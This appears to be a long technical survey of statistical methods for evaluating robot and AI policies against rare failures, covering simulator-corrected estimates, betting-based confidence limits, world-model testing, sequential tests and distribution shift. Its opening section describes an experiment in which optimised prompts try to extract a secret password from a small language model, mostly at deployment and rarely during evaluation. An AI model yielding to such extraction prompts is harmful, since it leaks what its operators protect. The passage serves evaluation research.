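In the first experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion weights had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strings of text optimised to extract it. The evaluation set had 44 prompts and the deployment set had 891, and the evaluation set usually contained none of these strings. In the second experiment, a policy had to cross an 8 × 8 grid. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. With 96 layouts for evaluation and 1,920 for deployment, the formula gives an 82%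 chance that the trap layouts appear only in deployment.

The table shows the factor by which squared error fell in forecasting the worst case. *Calibration* here means correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary training and calibration | under 20 | 26 |
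| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the new training made leaks about as rare as ordinary training did and changed the model's other behaviour far less. On the grid, it reduced the worst shortfall from the best possible reward by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. The benefit was much smaller for a language model with 8 billion weights, where squared forecast error fell by a factor of 1.4, or 1.65 with calibration, in an experiment with three repetitions.

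Schwarzer and Niekum tested the model on passwords and layouts it had not seen in training, but the training pools already contained optimised prompts and trap layouts. The remedy therefore works on kinds of failure the developer can already produce. The warehouse company could use it for the junction only if it knew that workers step out there, in which case it could also test the junction directly.

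## How much can simulated tests add to a few real ones?

The warehouse company could also build a simulator and run a million deliveries in it. If none ended in a collision, the rule of three would put the failure probability below 3 in a million, but only for the simulated warehouse. Real floors may be more slippery, and real workers may step out from behind shelves more often. More simulated deliveries would lower this upper limit but would give no information about the *sim-to-real gap*.

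The company could assume a maximum gap and add that maximum to the simulated limit. As Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, the resulting limit is valid only if the assumption is right, and a cautious assumption makes the limit loose. If the company allows for a gap of one percentage point, no amount of simulation can bring the limit below 1%. The alternative is to measure the gap with real trials.

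### Correcting the simulator with paired tests

In a paired test, the tester runs the same case once in reality and once in the simulator. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 70 of 100 real grasps and in 80 of the same 100 grasps in the simulator. It also succeeds in 76% of 100,000 other simulated grasps. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 points on the paired cases, so the tester subtracts 10 from 76 and estimates the real success rate at 66%. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials because the arm's simulated success rate was higher on the paired grasps (80%) than on the others (76%), which suggests that the paired grasps were easier than average.

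In general, with F for a real outcome and G for a simulated one,

estimate = β × (average G over the extra cases) + average of (F − β × G) over the pairs,

where β is a coefficient that the tester chooses. In the example it is 1. Over many repetitions, the two terms containing G cancel and only the average of F remains. The estimate is therefore centred on the real rate even if the simulator is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states this for any fixed coefficient. A simulator that tossed coins would add noise but no bias. The pairs and the extra cases must, however, be independent draws from the same distribution, and that has to be the operational distribution if the result is to apply to real use.

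Statisticians call G a *control variate*. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same correction with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of simulated outcomes. For example, the model might classify many galaxies of which astronomers have labelled only a few.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much the correction can gain. With n pairs and k extra simulated cases, the variance of the estimate is

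(1/n) × Var(F − βG) + (β²/k) × Var(G).

It is smallest when β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and then equals

(Var(F)/n) × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on the same case. Var(F)/n is the variance from real trials alone. With 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.7 and ample simulation, the bracket is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the precision equals that of 100/0.51, or about 196, real trials. With only 100 extra simulated cases, it would equal that of about 132.

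| Correlation | Real trials that 100 pairs are worth, best coefficient | With a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

The last column assumes that real and simulated outcomes have the same variance. Simply adding the average difference then gives a worse estimate than real trials alone if the correlation is below 0.5.

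The tester also has to estimate the correlation from the pairs. If 100 pairs show a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79, so the pairs may be worth 150 to 260 real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives several hundred as the number of pairs needed to tell two correlations apart.

### Results on robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the correction to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. Their first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it handled other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single picture. They scored the policy on each object from 0 to 1, averaging over five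 starting positions. In the simulator they averaged over 20 slightly shifted starts for each real start, because a single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly.

With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation was about 0.7. The 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that width with real trials alone would take about 80, so the simulations saved about a quarter of them. The variance formula suggests that the 60 pairs should have matched about 110 real trials. Part of the shortfall is probably due to using an interval that is guaranteed for small samples. A difference between two scores can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, and the interval must allow for large differences missing from the sample. Badithela and colleagues note that the intervals in *Sim2Val* have no such guarantee. When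 they tested those intervals with a second simulator in place of reality, adding simulated cases could make the intervals miss the true value more often.

The second policy, a general-purpose robot model called π₀, gave a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of just over 20%. Its average score in simulation was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones, which came from a different collection. If the extra objects are harder, the correction lowers the estimate by about five points for a reason unrelated to the real objects.

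Luo and colleagues found a much larger gain in driving. They took recorded drives through intersections and rebuilt each scene in a simulator, with the same driving policy in both. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 real-simulated pairs plus 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 real samples. The simulator started from a recording of the scene it had to reproduce, which probably explains much of this agreement. The result also concerns an average distance, not the frequency of crashes.

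The same method barely reduced the variance for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate.

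### Using simulators to place bets

Chen and Weng use simulators without pairing any tests. For every possible value m of the real success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m before each real trial. If the result is y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (y − m),

where λ is the stake. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore rule out every m against which the gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

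The simulators only set the stakes. If they predict 90% success, the recommended stake against m = 50% is 1.6. Each success then multiplies the money by 1.8 and each failure by 0.2, so six successes in a row rule out 50%. If the simulators wrongly predict 10%, the gambler bets in the wrong direction and loses money. The interval then stays wide but is still valid, as Chen and Weng prove in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026). The program also gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fit the real results. In their experiments, Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real samples.

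### Learned world models as test environments

It takes months to build a simulator by hand with images realistic enough to test a policy that acts on camera input. A world model, the kind of learned simulator DreamTest uses to search for failures, can generate the images instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind trained the video generator Veo further on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras will show after a given movement. The policy chooses a movement, Veo generates the next images, and the policy responds to them. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

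The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The researchers then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials in total to check the predictions.

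*GigaWorld-1* (2026) evaluates a world model mainly by the correlation between real and simulated success rates across different policies. This is not the correlation in the variance formula. Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in reality and 30%, 50% and 70% in the world model. The correlation across policies is 1, however poorly the model predicts which scenes each policy fails in. The paired correction requires a model that predicts which scenes a single policy fails in.

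High correlations across policies therefore don't show how many real trials a world model could save. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, from 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy, and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports 0.87 after further training on real recordings. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. *PiL-World* (2026) starts real and generated runs from the same image and instruction, so a tester could calculate the correlation between their paired outcomes, which is the one needed to estimate the savings.

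World models can make a policy look better or worse than it is. In *WEAVER*, the models without the further training made policies look worse, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) attributes similar overestimates of success to failed grasps that a world model shows as successes, most often for policies that rarely succeed. Its own model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. Paired tests can correct the average for such mistakes, but they cannot show which of the extra simulated grasps should have failed.

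### Why rare failures benefit least

Suppose 100 paired deliveries end without a collision in either the warehouse or the simulator. Every difference is zero, so with a coefficient of 1 the corrected estimate equals the simulator's own rate, say 1 in 10,000, and its calculated standard error is tiny. But suppose the simulator contains no workers, while workers in the warehouse cause a collision in 1 of every 200 deliveries. The 100 real deliveries would still have a 61% chance of ending without a collision. With no failures to compare, the pairs cannot show whether the simulator and the warehouse fail in the same places. The real trials support only the 3% upper limit from the rule of three.

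Even a simulator of known quality would help little. Suppose it reproduces 80% of real failures and also shows a failure in 5% of the cases that go well in reality. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing sample sizes from such rates. Even with the best coefficient and many simulated tests, the gain from simulation shrinks as failures become rarer.

| Real failure probability | Correlation | Real trials that 100 pairs are worth |
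|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 245 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 186 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 100.1 |

When the real failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the simulator produces more than 600 false alarms for every real failure it reproduces. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes would have to be about 0.98 for 1,000 pairs of simulated and real trials to match the precision of 30,000 real trials.

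Badithela and colleagues saw the effect when they tested π₀ from three easy starting positions, where its average score was 0.983. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and their differences had twice the variance of the real scores, so simulation did not narrow the interval. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses model predictions to decide which cases to label, reports a related problem. On a data set of rare events, its confidence intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have.

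Betting methods have the same restriction. After a trial without a failure, the largest allowed bet against a failure probability p multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − p). To grow 1 unit to at least 20 after n such trials, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, which is the formula behind the rule of three. If no real trial fails, even a perfect simulator cannot bring the upper limit on the failure probability below the value this formula gives.

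### Choosing which real tests to run

A simulator can also help the tester decide where to spend the real trials. A false alarm then costs one trial and does not distort an estimate. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, repeat three steps:

1. The program picks out candidate cases that differ from those already tested in reality.
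2. It predicts the real result of each candidate with a model trained on the real tests so far, and adjusts the prediction with simulated results for similar cases, using a control variate.
3. The tester runs a varied selection of the cases with the worst predictions, and the program retrains the model on the results.

They tried this on a real four-legged robot, with 2,000 simulated runs and 30 real ones, ten of them random. The robot strayed too far from the commanded speed in about 60% of the tests, compared with 50% for an earlier search method. With only two repetitions, that difference could be due to chance. The most severe failures occurred in about 20% of the tests, and the earlier method found none.

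The benefit again depended on the correlation. In one task, software had to detect vehicles in real street scenes, and the simulator was a synthetic copy of those scenes. The correlation was about 0.5, and about 24% of the chosen cases were failures, compared with 14% when the program made the same number of predictions without the simulator. The most severe failures made up only 3% of the chosen cases with the simulator and 2% without it. In a driving task where the correlation was about 0.15 in the regions with failures, the simulator made little difference.

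The DeepMind team used Veo to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in reality. They generated scenes with hazards and ran the policy in them. In one, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The published examples show that some predictions come true, but not what share do.

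Like the model in importance-driven testing, a simulator can direct tests only towards dangers it represents at least roughly. The search by Parashar and colleagues partly addresses this limit by also favouring unfamiliar cases, but it measures unfamiliarity using only the features that someone chose to record.

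## How should a fixed budget be divided, and when may testing stop?

A tester who has sorted deliveries into kinds must decide how many of the 1,000 real trials to run on each. The best division depends on the aim. The warehouse company should run every trial at the junction if it wants to find collisions, but it has to divide the trials differently to measure or limit the failure probability.

### The most precise estimate

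Suppose a share wᵢ of all deliveries is of kind i, and the tester sees kᵢ failures in nᵢ trials of that kind. The estimate of p is the sum of wᵢ × kᵢ/nᵢ over all kinds, and its variance is

Σ wᵢ² × sᵢ² / nᵢ,

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. For a kind that fails with probability fᵢ, sᵢ equals √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)), which is close to √fᵢ if failures are rare.

One more trial of kind i lowers the variance by about wᵢ²sᵢ²/nᵢ², where wᵢ is the kind's share, sᵢ its standard deviation, and nᵢ its number of trials. If this reduction is larger for one kind than for another, moving trials from the second kind to the first lowers the variance. At the best split the reductions are equal, so nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × sᵢ. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

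For the warehouse robot, this gives the same nearly equal split as importance sampling did. With that split, 1,000 trials are as precise as about 26,000 random ones. Dividing the trials in proportion to the shares, with 990 ordinary trials and 10 at the junction, is only about 1% better than random testing.

The calculation requires rough knowledge of the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. If ordinary deliveries actually failed once in 1,000, the best split would give them 97% of the trials. With an equal split, 1,000 trials would then be only about as informative as 560 random ones.

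A small pilot study would not solve this. In 100 trials of each kind, the tester can expect one collision at the junction and almost certainly none elsewhere. The estimated standard deviation for ordinary deliveries would then be zero, so the formula would assign no further trials to 99% of the robot's work. The tester has to use a cautious guess of the standard deviation instead.

### The limit after no failures

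Now suppose that engineers have repaired the robot's behaviour at the junction, and the company wants an upper limit on the new failure probability. It runs nᵢ trials of each kind and sees no collision. The probability of that result is the product of (1 − fᵢ)^nᵢ over all kinds, which is at most e^(−Σ nᵢfᵢ). If Σ nᵢfᵢ were above 3.0, a record without a failure would have a probability below 5%. With 95% confidence, therefore,

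Σ nᵢ × fᵢ ≤ 3.0.

The failure probability is p = Σ wᵢfᵢ, which can also be written as Σ (wᵢ/nᵢ) × nᵢfᵢ. Replacing each ratio wᵢ/nᵢ with the largest one gives

p ≤ 3 × (largest wᵢ/nᵢ).

The worst case is a robot whose failures all belong to the kind with the largest ratio of operational share to trials. With N trials in total, this ratio is at least 1/N, because the shares add up to 1 and the trials to N. It equals 1/N only if the trials are divided in proportion to the operational shares. Without further assumptions, therefore, no split can bring the limit below the 3/N of random testing.

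In the table, the collisions and standard errors are for the original robot, and the limits apply to any robot that completes all its trials without a collision.

| Ordinary trials | Junction trials | Expected collisions | Standard error of the estimate | 95% upper limit after no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.1 × p | 0.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 0.62 × p | 0.6% |
| 100 | 900 | 9 | 1.03 × p | 3% |
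| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | no valid estimate | 99% |

Putting 900 trials at the junction leaves only 100 for the deliveries that make up 99% of use, so the limit is ten times as high as with random testing.

Targeted testing can reduce the upper limit on the failure rate only if the tester has outside reasons to think the neglected cases are safe. Suppose the records of an earlier, nearly identical robot justify the claim that ordinary deliveries fail less than once in 100,000. With that claim, 900 collision-free trials at the junction give a limit of 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 3/900, or about 1 in 23,000. This is about 70 times lower than the limit from 1,000 random trials, but it depends entirely on the claim about ordinary deliveries. If that claim is itself a confidence bound, its risk of error adds to the 5%.

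Some failures do more harm than others, which is another good reason to depart from the operational shares. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, compared test strategies by upper confidence bounds that take this harm into account. In the derivation above, this means multiplying each share by the harm a failure there would do. If a collision at the crowded junction does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the lowest limit on expected harm comes from 832 ordinary trials and 168 at the junction. The split of 990 and 10 would give a limit 17 times as high.

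### The debate about partition testing

Software engineers have long argued about a similar choice. In *partition testing*, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes, called subdomains, and runs at least one test in each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for the final tests of a program.

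Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing by simulation in 1984. In one case they divided the inputs into 25 subdomains and ran one test in each. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 5% of them. Partition testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure, even though these conditions seem to favour it, and 32 random tests did as well as the 25 partition tests. If dividing up the inputs takes much work, random testing finds faults with less effort.

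Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reran the simulation with many other settings, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They also thought the model was weak because the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should, and because nobody had chosen the subdomains with likely failures in mind. When they made inputs from the failure-prone subdomains rarer in use, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell as low as 77%.

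In another of Hamlet and Taylor's experiments, random tests seldom reached most of the subdomains. For programs with a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better if each of these seldom-reached subdomains had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing gains only by running more tests where failures are likely. They recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code with a history of failure, code written by the least experienced programmer, or code that makes its author uneasy.

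In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) compared partition testing with random testing by formal analysis instead of simulation. Partition testing does well if some subdomain has a high density of failures, but it can be many times weaker than random testing if the tester seldom samples the subdomains where the failures are. They also found that it is never worse than random testing when all subdomains have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this result to subdomains of any size, if each receives tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu describe proportional allocation as the only allocation that is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are.

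If wᵢ is the chance that a random test falls in subdomain i, proportional testing finds no failures with probability Π (1 − fᵢ)^(N × wᵢ), and random testing finds none with probability (1 − Σ wᵢfᵢ)^N. The first probability cannot exceed the second, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. The gain from proportional testing is often tiny. For the original warehouse robot, it raises the chance of seeing at least one collision in 1,000 trials from 9.61% to 9.65%. The guarantee that it does no worse than random testing matters more, because this holds even if the tester guesses wrongly about where the failures are. For the same reason, proportional testing gives the lowest upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails.

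The sharpest criticism of partition testing is that passing the tests gives little confidence in a low failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program must pass about 4.6 million random tests to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in a million. Passing one test in each of 100 subdomains shows only that it fails less than about once in 25. By the derivation above, even that figure holds only if the subdomains are about equally common in use. If one of them accounted for half of all use and received a single test, the upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 50%.

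Hamlet and Taylor nevertheless call partition testing essential to software development. It can reveal missing logic early and help locate faults, and they consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. They object to treating a clean result from partition tests as evidence of reliability.

### Testing until the result looks good

The limits so far assume that the tester chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the aim is to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. One fixed plan requires 299 trials without a failure, and another allows one failure in 473 trials. Under either plan alone, a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

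A tester who starts with the first plan and switches to the second after a failure gives the robot two chances to pass. The robot has a 5% chance of passing all of the first 299 trials and a 2.6% chance of failing once in those trials and then passing the next 174, for a total of 7.6%. If the tester continues to the plans that allow two, three, four and five failures, the last of which takes 1,049 trials, the chance rises to about 13%. With no limit on the number of trials, the robot would be certain to pass eventually, because its failure count would at some point fall far enough below average.

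Vincent and colleagues advise testers to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. Their bound would not hold if testers stopped once they had seen enough favourable outcomes.

In a harmless variation of the first plan, the tester may stop a failure-free run after any number of trials n and quote an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, but makes no claim once a failure occurs. The limit is false only if the robot completes enough trials without failing to bring 3/n below its true failure rate, and the chance of that is at most about 5%. The error rate rises only when the tester continues after a failure and still uses the fixed-sample limits.

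### Wald's sequential test

A *sequential test* specifies in advance how the tester will respond to every possible series of results. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, decides between two failure rates by comparing how well each explains the results. Suppose the tester wants to know whether p is 0.01 or 0.001, with a 5% risk of error either way. The comparison starts at 1, and

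- each pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

Testing stops in favour of 0.001 when the product reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and in favour of 0.01 when it falls to 1/19.

Without a failure, the product reaches 19 after 326 trials (ln 19/ln 1.0091). Each failure divides the product by ten, which takes about 254 more passes to make up (ln 10/ln 1.0091). A robot therefore needs 580 passes if it fails once and 835 if it fails twice. One early failure is not enough to stop the test with the opposite conclusion, but a second failure within the first 185 trials is.

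A robot that never fails must complete 326 trials under this test, 27 more than under the fixed plan of 299, but the tester may continue after a failure. A robot with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 72% chance of finishing in 326 trials and needs about 400 on average. A fixed plan that keeps both risks below 5% takes 628 trials and allows two failures. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, cite Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with the same error risks needs fewer trials on average when the choice is between two exact values.

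Wald's stopping limits are approximations, so the chance of accepting a robot that fails 1% of the time is about 5.1%. Raising the upper limit from 19 to 20 brings this below 5% but adds six trials to a failure-free run. A decision for 0.001 shows only that p is below 0.01, at the stated risk, and not that p is 0.001 or less. A robot that fails once in 255 trials could receive either verdict, because on average its results favour neither value.

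Very low failure rates take many trials to demonstrate, even with early stopping. Deciding whether the failure rate p is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 takes about 33,000 trials without a failure, slightly more than the rule of three requires to show that p is below 1 in 10,000.

### Limits that hold at every moment

Often the tester wants a limit on p rather than a choice between two values. A *confidence sequence* gives a new limit after every trial, with at most a 5% chance that any of these limits is ever wrong. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time, continue or stop for any reason, and report the latest limit.

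The betting argument that Chen and Weng use with simulators also produces such limits. To test a possible failure rate p, the gambler divides one unit of money evenly among all alternative rates from 0 to 1, and each part grows or shrinks like the product in Wald's test. After n trials without a failure, the gambler has

1/((n + 1) × (1 − p)^n).

As before, the tester rules out every p against which the gambler has reached 20 units. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on p is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% if the number of trials was fixed in advance. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the two limits are 1.24% and 0.47%.

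In this example, the freedom to stop at any time makes the limit about three times as high. The tester can reduce that increase by placing more of the money on low failure rates, but the limit then rises more steeply if the robot fails. The tester has to choose these bets before the trials too.

### Comparing two policies

Developers often need to know which of two policies is better, for instance whether a new version improves on the old one. If the results are close, they may add a few trials and repeat the analysis. Snyder and colleagues simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates, and found that repeating the test as results arrived produced false claims of improvement more often than the 5% it was set to allow.

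Their own method, STEP, requires the tester to set a maximum number of trials and an accepted risk of error. It then works out the stopping rule before the first trial:

1. A computer lists every pair of success counts that the two policies could have after each round, in which both policies run once.
2. It divides the risk evenly among the rounds. With a maximum of 500 rounds and a risk of 5%, each round adds 0.01 percentage points.
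3. For each round in turn, it marks as many pairs as possible as reasons to stop and declare the new policy better. The chance of having stopped by then must stay within the accumulated risk if the two policies are equally good, whatever their common success rate.

The tester can also stop in favour of the old policy, using the same calculation with the two policies swapped. If the trials run out first, the test is inconclusive.

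Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two existing methods. An *anytime-valid* test needs no maximum number of trials, while Lai's method requires one and works best when it is large. As a benchmark, they added a version of Wald's test that was given the success rates, which a real tester would not know in advance. The first three tasks used real robots and the other three used a simulator. The spill task compared one policy under two conditions, a familiar white towel and an unfamiliar green one.

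| Task | Success rates | Maximum | STEP | Anytime-valid | Lai | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 200 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Wiping up a spill | 40% and 82% | 200 | 14 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Putting a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 26 |
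| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 119 | 192 | 123 | 128 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 199 | 329 | 403 | 135 |

The last four columns give the number of trials per policy before a decision. When the difference was large, every method decided quickly, except Lai's on the spill task, and STEP had little or no advantage. Its advantage was greatest for the cubes, where it needed 40% fewer trials than the anytime-valid test. Each figure comes from a single series of results, so the figures partly reflect luck. In the eggplant task, for example, STEP even finished before the benchmark.

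STEP needed a total of 351 trials per policy across the three simulated tasks, whereas running 500 for each task would have required 1,500. Snyder and colleagues accepted a 1% risk of error in each task, so the risk of making at least one false claim across the three was at most 3%.

The carrot task compared two openly available robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA. The test reached no verdict, but the policies may still differ. If their true success rates were 68% and 76%, the tester would need to allow up to 500 trials per policy to detect the difference reliably, about ten times as many as researchers usually run.

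Rare failures make comparison even harder. Suppose one warehouse robot collides on average once in 10,000 deliveries and another collides twice. Even with a fixed number of trials, each robot would need to make roughly 80,000 deliveries, with about 24 collisions in total, for a 50% chance of showing the difference.

### How few samples could be enough?

*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks how many samples a tester needs to decide whether a policy's average reward is above a target. The tester can choose any state and action and observe one random next state, which is possible in many simulators. The share of samples for each state and action is fixed in advance, and the tester decides only when to stop.

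They prove a lower limit on the average number of samples. As the accepted risk of error δ becomes very small, no reliable method can need fewer than about

ln(1/δ) / min Σ ω × KL(true, alternative).

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and ω is the share of samples each pair receives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average sample gives for the true probabilities over the alternative ones. The minimum is over all environments in which the correct answer would be the opposite, and it selects the one that the chosen samples distinguish most slowly from the real environment.

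When all trials are of one kind and can only pass or fail, the formula reduces to Wald's test. If the true failure rate is 0.001 and the target is 0.01, the divergence is 0.0067 per trial, and a 5% risk requires about 3.0/0.0067, or 445 trials.

The formula also shows that the best split for estimating a failure rate may not be the best for deciding whether that rate is below a limit. Suppose the company wants to know whether the original warehouse robot fails less than once in 1,000 deliveries. At a 5% risk of error, the formula gives about 4,200 trials if they follow the operational shares and about 6,600 if half are at the junction. The equal split needs more trials because it tests ordinary deliveries too rarely to rule them out quickly as the problem. These figures are rough because 5% is not a very small risk.

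The most troublesome alternative is hard to compute in a larger environment because the set of alternatives is not convex, meaning that the average of two environments in which the policy misses its target can be one in which it meets it. Ariu and colleagues reverse the problem by limiting how far an alternative may be from the observed data and looking for the one that pushes the policy's reward furthest towards the opposite answer. This is like training a policy for an opponent who chooses the next state after each action, so existing training methods can solve it. Their algorithm, PTST, stops when even the worst environment within the limit gives the same answer as the data. They prove that its average number of samples approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero.

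In experiments with two, three and five states, and with as many actions as states, PTST needed fewer samples than a method adapted from a related problem at every risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10¹⁵. These experiments used a simpler way of finding the worst environment, for which the proof does not hold.

At ordinary levels of confidence, the algorithm may still be far from the lower limit. Before stopping, it requires evidence of ln(1/δ) plus an allowance for not knowing the environment, where δ is the accepted risk of error. With two states and 1,000 evenly divided samples, a 5% risk adds 3 to the threshold and the allowance adds 26. With five states, the allowance is about 340, so most of the samples would go towards learning how the environment works. PTST, like importance-driven testing, also needs a finite list of states.

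## When do more tests not bring more confidence?

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure probability of 0.3% after 1,000 passes and 0.03% after 10,000, but only under certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets for such a claim. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use, be independent of each other, number more than 100 and contain no failure, and the tester must have an adequate way of detecting failures. With a learned policy, the tester also assumes that the policy doesn't change after the tests and behaves the same way in tests as in use. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, further passes still lower the calculated limit, but the real failure probability may be far above it.

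### Tests that differ from use

As in importance sampling, let μ(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of situation x in real use and in the tests, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails there. Suppose no importance weight μ(x)/q(x) is larger than B, so that no situation is more than B times as common in use as in testing. Then

Σ μ(x) × f(x) ≤ B × Σ q(x) × f(x).

The left side is p, and the sum on the right is the failure probability that the tests measure. The tester can therefore multiply an upper limit from the tests by B to get an upper limit that holds in use.

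Suppose the warehouse company ran its 1,000 collision-free trials in a quiet month, when 1% of deliveries passed the junction, and expects 10% to pass it before Christmas. B is then 10, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. The actual collision rate can also rise tenfold. For the original warehouse robot, which has 99% of its collisions at the junction, the rate would rise from about one in 10,000 deliveries to about one in 1,000.

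No value of B is large enough if the robot can meet something in use that could not have come up in the tests. If the company installs a ramp after the trials and 2% of deliveries use it, the robot might fall off every time, so the trials cannot support a limit on the failure rate below 2%. If nobody knows how many deliveries will use the ramp, the trials give no limit.

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with five kinds of event and 3,000 failure-free tests, only six of which (0.2%) cover the rarest kind. If the proportions match real use, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.1%. If the rarest kind actually makes up 10.2% of use, 51 times its share of the tests, then B is 51 and the limit rises to 5.1%, about what 59 failure-free tests would give. An exact calculation gives 4.0%.

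A tester who is unsure of the proportions can run extra tests to guard against errors in them. With 300 more tests of the rarest kind, the worst limit in the example falls to about 0.2%. With 300 more of every kind, the original 0.1% holds even if any one kind is ten percentage points more common than expected. Bishop and Povyakalo expect the number of extra tests to be modest in practice. For example, 50 very rare kinds that each need at least five tests would add at most 250 tests to a programme of 4,600.

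If the tester knows the new proportions of cases, they can reweight the old results to match. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this for existing test suites, whose mix of cases rarely matches the modelled conditions of use. But if a common event was tested only six times, reweighting cannot make those results as informative as 300 tests would be.

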